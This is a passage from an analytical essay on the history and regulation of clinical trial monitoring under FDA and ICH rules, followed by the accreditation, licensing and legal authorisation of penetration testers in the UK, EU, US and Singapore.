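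In July 1975, FDA's commissioner told Congress that sponsors needed capable physicians to run their trials and that they "appear loath" to discuss the rules with an expert. A pilot survey in 1970 had found that sponsors feared antagonising investigators and did not routinely look at the raw patient data. A junior company employee questioning an eminent doctor was in much the same position as the young actress facing the acclaimed director in Adelaide Waldrop's example. In drug trials, the employer was also reluctant to challenge the doctor, because the doctor could go and work for a competitor.

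FDA disputed some of GAO's analysis, stating in its proposed rule *Obligations of Clinical Investigators of Regulated Articles* (1978) that most of the violations neither put subjects at significant risk nor compromised the studies. Violations such as lost pill counts and missing signatures do vary in seriousness, but FDA had approved drugs on this evidence and so had reason to play the problem down. It did not contest the main finding, that sponsors had been legally required to monitor trials since 1963 and many had not done it well.

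Funding followed quickly in the summer of 1976, when Congress gave FDA $16.3 million and authorised more than 600 new posts to watch over research. The agency set up a Bioresearch Monitoring Program to inspect sponsors, monitors and investigators regularly. Together, these changes probably strengthened monitors' position more than any change in the wording of their duty, because sponsors now had to expect inspectors to ask to see what their monitors had done.

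### Why the rule took ten years

On 27 September 1977 FDA proposed new regulations, Part 52, on the obligations of sponsors and monitors. They would have required the sponsor's monitor to visit investigators periodically and check their report forms against individual patients' records. A companion proposal on investigators, Part 54, followed in August 1978. The next final rule to cover monitoring appeared on 19 March 1987, which looks like a ten-year delay.

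The 1987 rule came from a different project, a general rewrite of FDA's drug approval regulations that began with concept papers in October 1979. FDA set out the half on experimental drugs in *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983) and finished the half on marketing applications in 1985. The drafters expected Parts 52 and 54 to be in force by the time they finished, so they did not work systematically through the duties of sponsors and investigators. But neither part was final by 1987. FDA explained in the preamble to the finished rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), that it had therefore kept most of the old obligations in "substantially the same" form.

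So monitoring was a legal duty throughout those ten years, but sponsors avoided more exact requirements. FDA took up only a few points from the 1977 proposal. It rejected the most demanding one, mandatory audits of patients' records, although it called such audits "extremely important". A sponsor would only have to state, when it submitted a trial's results, whether anyone had audited the records.

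The preamble does not explain why Parts 52 and 54 stalled, but some reasons seem likely. FDA was slow with rules of every kind. *FDAwide Automated Regulation Tracking System Needed*, an article in the trade newsletter The Pink Sheet about a later GAO study, reports that 301 proposed FDA regulations were still unfinished in April 1991. The agency eventually began withdrawing old proposals in bulk, partly because critics complained that the backlog diluted its efforts (FDA (1994)). There was also little urgency, since the 1963 duty remained in force and the new inspectors could enforce it. The political mood had changed as well. FDA presented the 1987 rule as a way to speed up drug development, give sponsors more freedom in early trials and save them a net $4.9 million a year. Compulsory audits would have fit poorly with those aims.

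The disclosure requirement was a clever, inexpensive substitute for mandatory audits. FDA explained that knowing whether a sponsor had audited the records might affect how closely the agency inspected the data itself. This information would matter most for trials in countries where FDA did not inspect. A sponsor could legally skip the audit, but it had to tell the officials who would decide whether its drug could go on sale.

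### The monitor reports and the sponsor acts

The 1987 text is in Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the published collection of American federal rules. Each duty connects to the next.

The sponsor must ensure "proper monitoring" of its trials and must choose a monitor "qualified by training and experience" (sections 312.50 and 312.53). It must give FDA the name and title of the person responsible for monitoring. It must monitor the progress of every trial under its application (312.56). If it discovers that an investigator is breaking the rules, the plan for the trial or the signed investigator's agreement, it must promptly either bring the investigator into compliance or stop sending the drug, end that investigator's part in the trial and notify FDA. If the sponsor decides that the drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop, within five working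 days, the trials that present that risk.

The monitor personally holds none of these duties or powers. A monitor who finds forged consent forms writes a report, and the sponsor decides whether the investigator can be corrected or must be removed from the trial. FDA can inspect the sponsor's records of that decision.

This gives sponsors a strong reason to hire monitors. It also gives them a good reason to listen, because a sponsor that ignores a bad report leaves written evidence against itself. Sponsors have a commercial reason to listen too. When FDA bars a dishonest investigator from testing drugs, it examines every application that relies on that investigator's data, and it can refuse or withdraw approval if the remaining data are too weak. A company can thus lose a drug it spent years developing because of a hospital's sloppy records.

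The qualification clause is much weaker. FDA did not define the training or experience monitors need, name an examination or keep a register, so the sponsor judges who is qualified. The clause still requires more than the studios' "best efforts" clause on intimacy coordinators, and a drug sponsor can't use a shortage of monitors as an excuse.

The 1987 rule also included little about monitors' access. It required investigators to let FDA officers read and copy their records, but its list of investigators' duties did not include admitting the sponsor's monitor. Sponsors had to secure that access by contract, and they usually could because they were paying the investigators.

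The chain also has a gap, because section 312.56 obliges the sponsor to notify FDA when it ends an investigator's participation but not when it brings the investigator back into compliance. A company could therefore learn of suspicious data, deal with it privately and keep the site running. In February 2010 FDA proposed to close much of this gap by requiring sponsors to report any evidence that somebody had falsified trial data. Industry criticised the proposal, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Cancels Proposed Rule On Clinical Trial Malfeasance*. FDAnews' *FDA Drops Proposed Rule Requiring Sponsors to Report Falsified Clinical Data* (2018) reports that FDA dropped it in October 2018, having decided that it no longer needed the rule to protect subjects or ensure honest data. A monitor's suspicion of fraud still goes first to the company paying for the trial, which decides whether to pass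 it on.

### Monitoring becomes an industry

A sponsor can hire a contract research organisation, a company that runs all or part of a trial for a fee, instead of employing its own monitors. Two of the largest, Quintiles and Parexel, were founded in 1982. In 1987 FDA noted that the use of these companies had become increasingly common and added them to its rules, describing this as acknowledging existing practice.

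Under section 312.52 a sponsor can transfer any or all of its duties to a contract research organization in writing. Any duty not listed in the document stays with the sponsor. The contractor must then follow the same regulations as a sponsor and faces the same penalties. One commenter on the 1977 proposal asked FDA to state that it would not punish a sponsor for its contractor's failures if the sponsor had transferred the duties properly. FDA thought such a statement unnecessary but said it did not contemplate action against a sponsor solely for those failures. The sponsor would still be responsible for the quality of the data it submitted.

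This let drug companies buy monitoring from contractors. A drug company running one large trial might need dozens of monitors in several countries for two years and then none. A contractor could train monitors in large groups, move them from one client's trial to the next and sell their visits as a budget item. Thousands of people could now make a career of monitoring, which had been a task within a drug company's medical department.

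Using contractors also put monitors one step further from decisions about hospitals. A contractor's monitor reports to the contractor, which reports to the sponsor, and perhaps only the sponsor has the nerve or the authority to drop a prominent hospital. The contractor wants to keep its client, the sponsor wants its trial to finish on time, and the hospital supplies the patients. None of the three has an obvious interest in reports of problems. But all three fear an inspection, and that fear strongly influenced how monitoring developed.

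### From "a representative number" to every number

In January 1988, FDA issued the first American standard devoted to the monitor's job, the *Guideline for the Monitoring of Clinical Investigations*. It is a process standard only a few pages long. Its docket number suggests that the agency had opened the file in 1982.

The guideline lists physicians, nurses, engineers, veterinarians and clinical research associates as possible monitors, depending on the product. A monitor need not be able to diagnose or treat the disease under study, as long as someone who can is in the direct line of data review. Before a trial begins, the monitor should visit the site to check that the investigator understands the protocol, the consent rules and the need to account for the drug, and has enough time, patients and facilities. Later visits should be frequent enough to confirm that all this remains true. After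 each visit, the monitor or sponsor should record the findings and any action taken on them, partly so that FDA can tell whether the sponsor is meeting its obligations.

FDA advised monitors to compare a sample of patients' files, "a representative number," with the investigator's reports. It also stated that the principles were not legal requirements and that a sponsor could develop different procedures.

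It added, however, that a sponsor with different procedures might want to submit them for review, to avoid using methods that FDA "might later determine to be inadequate". It also described personal contact between monitor and investigator as the most effective way to keep a trial in order. A cautious company therefore had reason to visit often and check everything. That could only cost money, whereas checking a sample might lose it an approval if an inspector later found an error outside the sample.

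The international rules also encouraged this without requiring it. In 1990 regulators and drug industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan set up a body, now called the International Council for Harmonisation, so that companies would not have to repeat trials for each market. It circulated a draft guideline on Good Clinical Practice in 1995 and adopted the final version in 1996. Under this guideline the sponsor appoints monitors, documents their qualifications and gets a written report after every visit. Monitors should check that the trial protects participants and follows the protocol, and that its data are accurate, complete and verifiable from source documents, meaning the original hospital records.

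Under the 1996 guideline, the investigator and the hospital should let monitors see the original records, access that the American rule had left to contracts. The consent form should tell participants that monitors will see these records. Until 2026, intimacy coordinators had no contractual right to see the scenes they were supposed to oversee.

The guideline also had a stricter rule on misconduct than the American one. If monitoring uncovers serious or persistent violations, the sponsor should end the investigator's participation and promptly tell the regulators. It generally expected on-site visits before, during and after a trial, but it let companies use statistical sampling to choose which data to check. Like FDA's 1988 document, it did not require monitors to check every entry.

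The guideline's legal force depends on the country. FDA published it as non-binding guidance in 1997, and Japan put its own version into a ministerial ordinance that same year. European Union law requires trials to follow good clinical practice, and the EU regulation that has applied since January 2022 directly requires sponsors to monitor their trials adequately, but lets them decide how much monitoring to do based on the trial's characteristics. An American company that wants to sell in all three markets still has to meet the strictest of these requirements.

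By 2011 it was normal in the industry to check all trial data. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership between FDA and Duke University, surveyed how organisations monitored their trials and found a range of methods. For major trials of effectiveness, drug and device companies typically sent monitors to each site every four to eight weeks. FDA used the survey in draft guidance that year, and explained that companies did this at least partly because they believed FDA preferred frequent visits and "100% verification of all data" (reproduced in Policy & Medicine, *FDA Draft Guidance*, 2011). The survey also found that the rationale for any particular approach "does not appear to be evidence-based" (Pink Sheet, *FDA Urges Centralized Clinical Trial Monitoring Over Frequent On-Site Visits*, 2011).

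FDA's explanation is convenient for the agency, since it attributes full checking, the industry's largest monitoring expense, to a misunderstanding. The phrase "at least partly" leaves room for other causes. Companies whose products depend on an inspector's good opinion will copy whatever has passed inspection before, and contractors had no reason to talk clients out of buying visits. But the agency's account fits the documents. Neither the 1988 guideline nor the 1996 one requires full checking, and in 1987 FDA deliberately refused to make any record audit compulsory.

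### Undoing the habit

In August 2013, the FDA published the final version of the guidance, *Oversight of Clinical Investigations: A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring*, to help sponsors develop monitoring plans that match the risks of each trial (FDA, 2013). Risk-based monitoring means first working out which errors could hurt participants or spoil the result, then concentrating on those. In a heart drug trial, a monitor might check every consent form, reported heart attack and dose, but only a few of the patients' recorded heights. Staff at a central office can also compare data from all the sites by computer to find odd patterns, such as a hospital where nobody ever misses an appointment or where every blood pressure reading ends in zero, and send a monitor to the sites that stand out.

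RAPS, the news service of a professional society for regulatory staff, reported at the time that the agency had repeated its account of the misunderstanding in the final text. Almost a year later, sponsors and contractors were still examining the document and discussing how to proceed, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine. Their caution was reasonable, because guidance binds neither companies nor the agency's inspectors. A firm that cut its visits would not find out until the next inspection or the approval stage whether the inspectors agreed with the guidance.

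In November 2016, the International Council for Harmonisation revised Good Clinical Practice to say that sponsors should take a systematic, risk-based approach to monitoring. Sponsors could now combine site visits with central monitoring, or use central monitoring alone where they could justify it, as long as they recorded their reasons. The council also told sponsors to oversee the work they contracted out, including work their contractors subcontracted.

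FDA drafted further guidance, in question-and-answer form, in March 2019. The trade association for contract research organisations still found it too timid. Its spokesman, Doug Peddicord, wanted the agency to present risk-based monitoring as best practice and to push more directly for an end to full checking. This is striking because the association's members earn money from site visits, although they also sell central monitoring. When the covid-19 pandemic closed many hospitals to visiting monitors in 2020, sponsors had to rely more on remote checks whether or not they trusted them. RAPS noted that the final guidance differed substantially from the draft. FDA calls monitoring a "quality control tool" in the final version and repeats that guidance does not generally create legally enforceable duties.

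The latest revision of Good Clinical Practice, adopted in January 2025, treats monitoring as one of several ways for a sponsor to control a trial's quality, and calls for monitoring in proportion to the risk. Monitoring can include visits in person, remote checks of a site and central analysis of the data. Over thirty-seven years, the official standard has moved from recommending personal contact to treating visits as one option among others. Regulators spent fourteen of those years trying to reverse a practice they had never required.

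The episode matters for the monitors' authority because this checking was much of their job. If a company pays for a visit every six weeks to compare thousands of numbers, it will hire people who are patient and accurate. Judging whether an investigator is cutting corners takes different experience, and the investigator is more likely to listen to somebody who has it. A company that gives up full checking needs fewer hours from its monitors, but it needs monitors with better judgement.

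### A large occupation with no licence

Monitors formed professional associations after the law had created demand for their work. FDA first required sponsors to monitor trials in 1963. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP) was founded under another name in 1976, and the Society of Clinical Research Associates (SOCRA) in 1991. In Wilensky's typical sequence, associations come first and legal protection comes towards the end. Monitors could reverse this order because the law required monitoring but left open who should do it.

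ACRP began certifying research staff in the early 1990s, and SOCRA followed within a few years. Candidates must have worked in clinical research and must pass an examination, and they must renew the certificate periodically. Neither FDA nor Good Clinical Practice requires a monitor to hold a certificate, and a sponsor can meet the rule on qualifications with training records and a curriculum vitae. A certificate helps a monitor get jobs and promotions, but an uncertified monitor has the same standing at a hospital.

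Employers instead tend to rely on experience. Contract research organisations have commonly asked applicants for about two years of monitoring experience, which newcomers can't get until someone hires them. Intimacy coordinators face the same problem with the union registry. The larger contractors get around this by running their own training schemes for graduates and nurses, while their competitors find it cheaper to recruit people those schemes have trained.

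Industry surveys have often put yearly turnover among American monitors at a fifth or more, partly because the travel is tiring and changing employers is a quick way to a higher salary. A hospital may deal with several monitors during a three-year trial, each of whom has to learn the protocol and the people. The legal duty doesn't prevent this, because it requires the sponsor to have a qualified monitor but not to keep the same one. A new monitor still has the sponsor's authority, and a hospital can't refuse to show the files because the monitor is young. But a newcomer is less likely to notice that something is wrong, and may hesitate to press a senior doctor about it.

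Licensing monitors might raise the minimum standard of competence, and it would give them something to lose if they ignored misconduct. It would also shrink the supply of monitors when employers already complain of shortages, and FDA would have to define competence, which it has left to sponsors since 1963. FDA has had little reason to do so, since it can hold the sponsor responsible for a bad monitor and the sponsor has far more to lose.

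The US federal classification of occupations, last revised in 2018, has no category for clinical monitors. The Labor Department's occupational database, O*NET, has an entry for clinical research coordinators, who run trials from the hospital's side, and files it under natural sciences managers. The government therefore publishes no headcount, average wage or turnover rate for monitors. The next revision of the classification is due in 2028, 65 years after sponsors first had to monitor their trials.

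## Penetration testing: government buyers, industry accreditation and financial regulation

The law required clinical monitors' work before they had a professional association or an examination. Penetration testers waited much longer for anything comparable. Small teams were breaking into American military computers with official approval by the early 1970s, but Britain did not start approving testing firms until 1999, and most businesses were not required to commission a test until the payment card industry introduced a rule in 2004. By then, both the United States and Britain had made it a crime to break into a computer without the owner's permission.

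### Tiger teams

In the 1960s the American armed forces wanted many people to share each of their expensive computers, even people not cleared to see everything stored on them. In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency set up a task force on the problem, chaired by Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation. Ware's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) presented its findings. The Pentagon kept the report classified until 1975, although the Defense Science Board, which oversaw the work, acknowledged that a well-stocked technical library held the same information.

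Meanwhile, "tiger teams" were attacking military and commercial systems to show how weak they were. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force with a panel of specialists, called the value of these teams "questionable" because their results depended heavily on who was on them. A successful attack proved that the system had a flaw, but a failed attack would not have proved that it had none, since a better team might still get in. This problem had not yet arisen, because every known tiger team had succeeded.

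Anderson identified a lasting difficulty for penetration testers. A client who receives a clean report can't tell whether the system is secure or the tester is weak, so testers can't earn trust from their results alone. Most later schemes try to solve this by vouching for the tester. Anderson's panel instead wanted a research programme to build security into computers from the start, because it did not believe anyone could add it afterwards.

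The Air Force kept testing anyway, and in 1974 it attacked Multics, an operating system with a reputation for good security, and found several holes that its engineers could then repair. According to *The History Of Ethical Hacking And Penetration Testing* (Braue, 2025), the Defense Department's "Orange Book" set the first minimum requirements for such testing in 1983. It called for at least 20 hours of testing by a team with two or more computer science graduates. But the Orange Book covered computer products that the government might buy, so it didn't help a company that wanted someone to attack its own network.

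### A crime without permission

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a federal crime to break into many kinds of computer. In Britain, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prestel, an early online service, and read Prince Philip's mailbox. The House of Lords ruled in 1988 that the law on forgery did not cover what they had done, and Parliament responded by passing the Computer Misuse Act in 1990. Under the act, anyone who gains access to a computer knowing that they have no authority to do so commits an offence, whatever their motive, so penetration testers need the owner's consent to work legally.

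Braue argues that the American law pushed testing towards the large consulting firms, which could give their staff legal protection and sell clients further services based on what they found. A company that sells testing software sponsored the article, but the argument is plausible, since a lone tester could hardly afford a dispute over whether a client had agreed to a test.

Much of the skill belonged to hackers with no employer. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* describes how hackers of the 1990s made themselves acceptable as professionals, partly by publishing the vulnerabilities they found. Free tools also made the trade easier to enter. SATAN, a scanner released in 1995, let people with modest skills map a network and list its likely weaknesses. By the late 1990s a buyer could choose between consultants, reformed hackers and people with little skill beyond running a scanner,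 and had no independent way to tell them apart.

### CHECK: authority through purchasing

The British government had this problem as a buyer. Its adviser on protecting official computers was CESG, a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that later became part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CESG created the IT Health Check Service, known as CHECK, to approve private firms that could test government systems. The best evidence for its start date comes from a member, the testing company Intertek NTA, which was one of four founding members in 1999 according to Intertek's *PSN Code of Connection IT Health Check (ITHC)*.

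CHECK combined accreditation of firms with certification of individuals. Under an older version of the rules, NCSC's *Service Provision Guidelines*, a tester had to pass a practical examination called an "assault course" to lead a team. A firm with at least one such leader had "green light" status and could do CHECK work, and a firm that lost its last leader dropped to red. All staff on the work needed security clearance. Firms had to declare any commercial interest in the products they were testing and send the agency a copy of every report within a month. Agency staff could sit in on tests.

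Departments officially had to use these firms, but according to *Unauthorised Access*, a handbook on physical penetration testing, they hired whom they liked because CESG had "no executive power" to enforce the rule.

CHECK spread nonetheless, because it influenced the firms that sold tests. According to the same handbook, most British testing firms had CHECK status, and the hardest part of getting it was paying the fee. *Becoming a CHECK subscriber* (system account, 2006), a prospective member's post to a testers' mailing list, counted 28 fully certified firms and put the price at £7,200 for the company and £1,600 for each person taking the assault course. *Pen testing* (Buckley), an article from about the same period, reported that almost all tenders for testing asked for green status because there was no other standard, and that even IBM had only reached red. Overall demand was still small.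 A consultant at Computer Associates told Buckley that none of the company's clients had ever asked for a test.

A procurement officer who can't judge testers will welcome a list of approved ones, even if nobody enforces its use. This gave CHECK influence well beyond its formal powers, but only over organisations that had already decided to buy a test.

The government later gave public bodies a stronger incentive to hire testers. Those that wanted to join the Public Services Network, which linked central and local government, had to submit a health check report every year. CESG still could not order a council to hire a tester, but a council without a report risked losing its connection. *IT Health Check (ITHC)*, government guidance last updated in February 2022, tells central government bodies to choose a CHECK firm and lets others use firms approved by one of three industry schemes. It allows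 organisations with many devices to test a sample of at least a tenth of them.

Companies that sell CHECK tests still differ on when the duty to use CHECK applies. Pen Test Partners' *A buyers guide to CHECK in 2025* puts the threshold at information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest government classification, while Intertek puts it at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Most routine government business falls between the two thresholds.

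### CREST: the industry examines itself

Private companies could not rely on a scheme designed for government secrets. In 2006 testing firms set up CREST, originally the Council of Registered Ethical Security Testers, with government support. Like CHECK, it accredits firms and certifies people. A firm has to show how it protects client data, runs its operations, conducts tests, and vets and trains staff. It must also have a complaints procedure that lets a dissatisfied client go to CREST for independent arbitration.

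The examinations come in tiers. *Who can you trust?*, by CREST's president (Glover, 2016), gives 2,500 hours as the typical experience of an entry-level candidate. Candidates for the next level should have at least 6,000 hours, and those for the certified level at least 10,000. Everyone must resit every three years, and CREST reassesses its member companies every year.

Government and industry soon became dependent on each other. CESG could not run enough assault courses to meet demand, according to Knowles, Baron and McGarr in *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*. It began to accept examinations from CREST and two smaller bodies, Tigerscheme and the Cyber Scheme, as part of the route into CHECK. CESG reviewed and approved the questions. This gave CREST official standing it could not have given itself, and the government could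 use examiners it did not have to employ.

The arrangement's weak point became public in August 2020, when someone posted notes about CREST examinations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of the notes appeared to describe the contents of the practical tests. NCC Group, one of Britain's largest testing firms, acknowledged that the files included its internal training material, and CREST opened an investigation.

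The leak did more than damage one firm's reputation, because CHECK accepted CREST's examinations and any doubt about them also applied to the government's own list of approved testers. An examination of this kind has to run on computers prepared with planted weaknesses. These are expensive to rebuild, so examiners are tempted to reuse them, and a large firm that sends many candidates can build up a collective memory of the answers without anyone stealing a paper. *Unauthorised Access* had already warned readers retaking the assault course after three years not to "expect it to change much". The leak was discovered through an anonymous upload, not through CREST's annual assessments.

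CREST was also in an awkward position to investigate, because testing firms pay its fees and help to run it. Nearly all the current UK council members that CREST lists work for security companies, and the member who leads the development of new examinations works for DXC Technology, which sells penetration tests. Some of this is unavoidable, because outsiders could hardly write a good hacking examination. Medical colleges also rely on practising doctors as examiners, but Britain has a separate regulator, the General Medical Council, that can strike a doctor off. Penetration testing had no equivalent in 2020, so a tester who lost a CREST certificate could still sell tests to anyone who didn't ask for one.

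### What buyers still could not tell

In a study published in May 2015, five years before the leak, Knowles and colleagues at Lancaster University and the British Standards Institution asked people involved in penetration testing what was missing. They interviewed 32 people at 22 testing providers, 15 people at 12 client organisations, and representatives of seven industry and government bodies. Ten of the interviewees from providers worked for CHECK firms and 18 for CREST members. Approved firms were well represented, so the sample probably makes the trade look better than it is.

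Almost none of the interviewees wanted a new standard for individual testers. They thought that techniques changed too fast for a formal document to keep up and that CREST and the other examiners were already doing the job well. Many did want an independent professional body, like those in medicine or law, with the power to stop people practising. Managers tended to support this, but testers feared that it might one day restrict who could do security research.

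Buyers and sellers did not agree on what a "penetration test" was. Some providers exploited the weaknesses they found only if the client asked, and others sold a largely automated scan as a penetration test, which is more expensive. One client complained that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Even CHECK or CREST status did not always help clients tell providers apart, and providers said that clients therefore chose on price. Eighteen providers and five clients supported standard definitions, although there was not enough time to ask everyone.

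Clients receive a report at the end of a test, and one provider called competitors' reports "appalling". Clients wanted to know the underlying cause of each problem, but only seven of the 32 providers' staff said that their reports included this. Nine said that they supplied a "proof of concept", a command or short script that lets the client reproduce the weakness and later check the repair. Most firms preferred to sell a second test, and one provider admitted that leaving this material out was a business decision. Certifying testers' technical skill does not solve this problem, because how useful a skilled tester's report is can depend on what the employer wants to sell next.

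Clients also had reasons to want a weak test. Several organisations that needed a CHECK report to connect to the Public Services Network said that their peers deliberately narrowed the scope so that testers would find less. A bad report could threaten the connection and make an organisation look worse than others that had asked for an easier test. The rule that required testing thus encouraged clients to keep testers away from important systems. Drug sponsors have a similar interest in trials that find few problems, but they know that an inspector may later check the hospital records, whereas no inspector checks the servers that a council leaves untested.

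The study recommended common terms for the different kinds of test, guidelines for reports, and guidance for auditors on using test results to assess a company's security management. Providers strongly opposed a compulsory testing method, and the study advised against one. All the providers said they used their own methodology, usually adapted from free public guides.

### What CHECK and CREST have changed

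The current CHECK rules address several of these complaints. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the team leader to identify what testing would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses. If the customer insists on a test that the firm knows is inappropriate, the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The report must also list the systems left out, explain any reduction from the ideal scope, and state any other restrictions the customer imposed. The customer can still narrow the test, but there is now a written record, as there is when a drug sponsor overrules a monitor.

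Firms must send NCSC their reports on all systems below the SECRET classification. NCSC uses the reports to check the quality of firms' work and to look for weaknesses common across the public sector. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) acknowledges that some customers are uneasy about this and promises never to "name and shame" an organisation. The promise makes customers more willing to allow a thorough test, but it also means that the public, whose records are at stake, does not learn which bodies failed one. The guide warns buyers that NCSC has not assessed any firm's ability to test specialist industrial equipment, such as the controls of a power station.

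In November 2024 NCSC stopped using approved examinations as its criterion for individual testers and began requiring a professional title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, which NCSC describes as the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders need at least the "Principal" title and team members the "Practitioner" title, and both still need security clearance. The titles cover professional conduct and continuing development as well as technical knowledge, so remembering the material from an old examination should help a candidate less. The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* gives several reasons for requiring a title, including assurance of technical skill and a consistent benchmark across the industry.

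This brings testing closer to the professional body that many of the Lancaster interviewees had wanted, but with far less power than a medical regulator, since a tester who loses a title is excluded only from CHECK work.

CREST's newest rules cover testers' use of AI. On 28 July 2026 it opened applications for accreditation of firms that use AI in their services (Simpson 2026, writing for CREST). One addition to its standards covers how a firm governs its use of AI and what it tells clients, and another sets requirements for AI in penetration tests. In CREST's own research, 69% of testing providers already used AI and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about its use. CREST moved quickly for this field, having published principles in March and a charter in June, which more than 100 organisations signed.

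The new module is optional. No firm had completed it at launch, although CREST expected the first to do so within a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. Nick Benson, the chief executive, stressed that accreditation, unlike the charter, falls under CREST's complaints and disciplinary procedures. But a firm that uses AI carelessly can choose not to apply and keep its ordinary membership. The module will matter if buyers start asking for it in tenders, as they once did with CHECK's green status. Simpson added that CREST would soon take applications for a separate accreditation for firms that test AI systems.

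### Card companies, central banks and a licence

Neither CHECK nor CREST could make a shop or a bank commission a test. The rules that require tests come from organisations with power over those businesses.

| Rule | Who must test | How often | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card standard (2004) | Businesses that handle card payments | At least yearly, and after any significant change | Any competent tester, including independent staff; no certificate needed |
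| CBEST, United Kingdom (2014) | Major financial firms that regulators select | When regulators ask | Firms with CREST accreditation for this type of test |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, European Union (2025) | Financial firms that authorities select | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | Testers with recognised certification or a formal code of conduct; some firms may use their own staff |
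| Cybersecurity Act licensing, Singapore (2022) | Nobody, under the licensing rules | Not applicable | Licensed providers only |

The card companies' security standard had the widest reach. It applies by contract in most places, and a business that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) pointed out that the yearly penetration test requires no certificate, although it takes more judgement than the quarterly scan, which is mostly automatic and has to come from an approved vendor. That vendor proves its skill each year in a trial on the standard-setters' own systems, whereas an assessor decides whether a penetration test was good enough only after it is done. The standard's guidance recommends looking at testers' qualifications, and the only certifications for firms that it named were CHECK and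 CREST, so the two British schemes gained some influence abroad.

This rule created a very large market for tests but gave buyers little reason to pay for good ones. A shop that wants to keep taking cards needs a test that satisfies its assessor, and a cheap one may be enough. Providers told the Lancaster researchers that some clients were "just looking for a tick in the box" and resented any problems that testers found.

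Financial regulators chose fewer organisations and asked more of them. The Bank of England developed CBEST with CREST, the government and the industry. In an ordinary test, the client picks a system and the tester looks for weaknesses in it. In a CBEST test, specialists first study who is likely to attack the bank and how, and the testers then imitate those attackers against its live systems. Only a few people at the bank know in advance, so the test also shows whether its security staff notice the attack. Individual testers need CREST's advanced qualifications for this work. Glover described CBEST as the first scheme of its type led by a central bank.

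A bank must agree a repair plan with a regulator who has seen the test findings, whereas a shop can file its report and do nothing. The Bank of England has also extended the approach to a wider group of firms through a related scheme, STAR-FS. Its *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) sets out what testers' reports should contain, to make them more consistent. The Lancaster study had called for guidelines of that kind nine years earlier.

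The European Union put a similar test into law with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses. Most must test the systems behind their critical functions every year, using whatever methods suit them. Authorities also select the more important firms for "threat-led" penetration tests on live systems, with an attack phase of at least twelve weeks. External testers must be suitable and reputable, carry professional indemnity insurance, and either hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. A firm may use its own staff if the authority approves, but every third test must use outsiders. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders. No other rule in the table deals as directly with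 testers who depend on the organisation they test.

Since April 2022, Singapore has required a licence for anyone who sells penetration testing and for firms that monitor other companies' networks for attacks. Anyone who sells tests without a licence can be fined up to S$50,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The licence lasts two years and depends mainly on whether the people in charge are fit and proper. The government first proposed licensing individual practitioners too, but dropped the idea after the industry objected for much the same reasons that British testers gave the Lancaster researchers.

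This is a true licence, which intimacy coordinators and clinical monitors have never had, but it is weak evidence of competence and protects clients more from crooks than from poor testers. It also gives testers no new power over their clients, who can still set a narrow scope or ignore the report.

### Who can give permission

All these schemes assume that the client is entitled to authorise the attack, but this was disputed after a test in Iowa in 2019. The state court administration had hired Coalfire, an American security company, to test its security, including the physical security of its buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, set off the alarm and waited for the police.

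The testers showed the deputies a letter of authorisation with the names of state officials to call. The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and arrested them anyway, arguing that the courthouse belonged to the county and the state had no right to let anyone break into it. They spent about 20 hours in jail before being released on bail of $50,000 each, and prosecutors charged them with burglary and possession of burglary tools.

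Their client, the court administration, confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said it had not intended or expected forced entry into a building. The contract documents were ambiguous about which methods and hours they allowed. In October the chief justice of Iowa, Mark Cady, apologised to state senators for the affair. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The two men sued, and in January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, Dallas County agreed to pay them $600,000.

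The law eventually vindicated the testers, but the case exposed a common weakness in how testers obtain permission. When a test involved a third party's systems, most providers in the Lancaster study had the client sign a statement that it had the legal authority to allow the test. One explained that it was "too time-consuming to check it all". Only a minority insisted on hearing from the third party, unless it was a cloud computing company. Iowa's court administration had also given its consent in writing. A tester who relies on the client's word bears the risk that the client is mistaken, and an arrest for burglary is serious in a trade that depends on background checks.

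Testers also lose work because they are unsure about the law. Knowles and colleagues found that few of the providers they asked knew the rules for tests outside Britain, although the larger ones had legal departments to consult. One small firm had turned down several enquiries from the United States because it did not know how well the law would protect it.

### Researchers without a contract

People who look for flaws without an invitation have even less protection. They include academics, hobbyists and professional testers who notice a weakness in a system outside their contract. Many companies now publish a policy that permits such research on their products, and some pay for the results. Without such a policy, the researcher depends on the company's goodwill and the prosecutor's judgement.

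The US Justice Department announced on 19 May 2022 that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make the kind of device or service tested safer. Demanding money to keep quiet about a flaw does not qualify.

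The policy reassures researchers but gives them no legal rights. A later administration can withdraw it, state prosecutors don't have to follow it, and companies can still sue under the same act. It would not have helped DeMercurio and Wynn, whom a county charged with burglary under state law.

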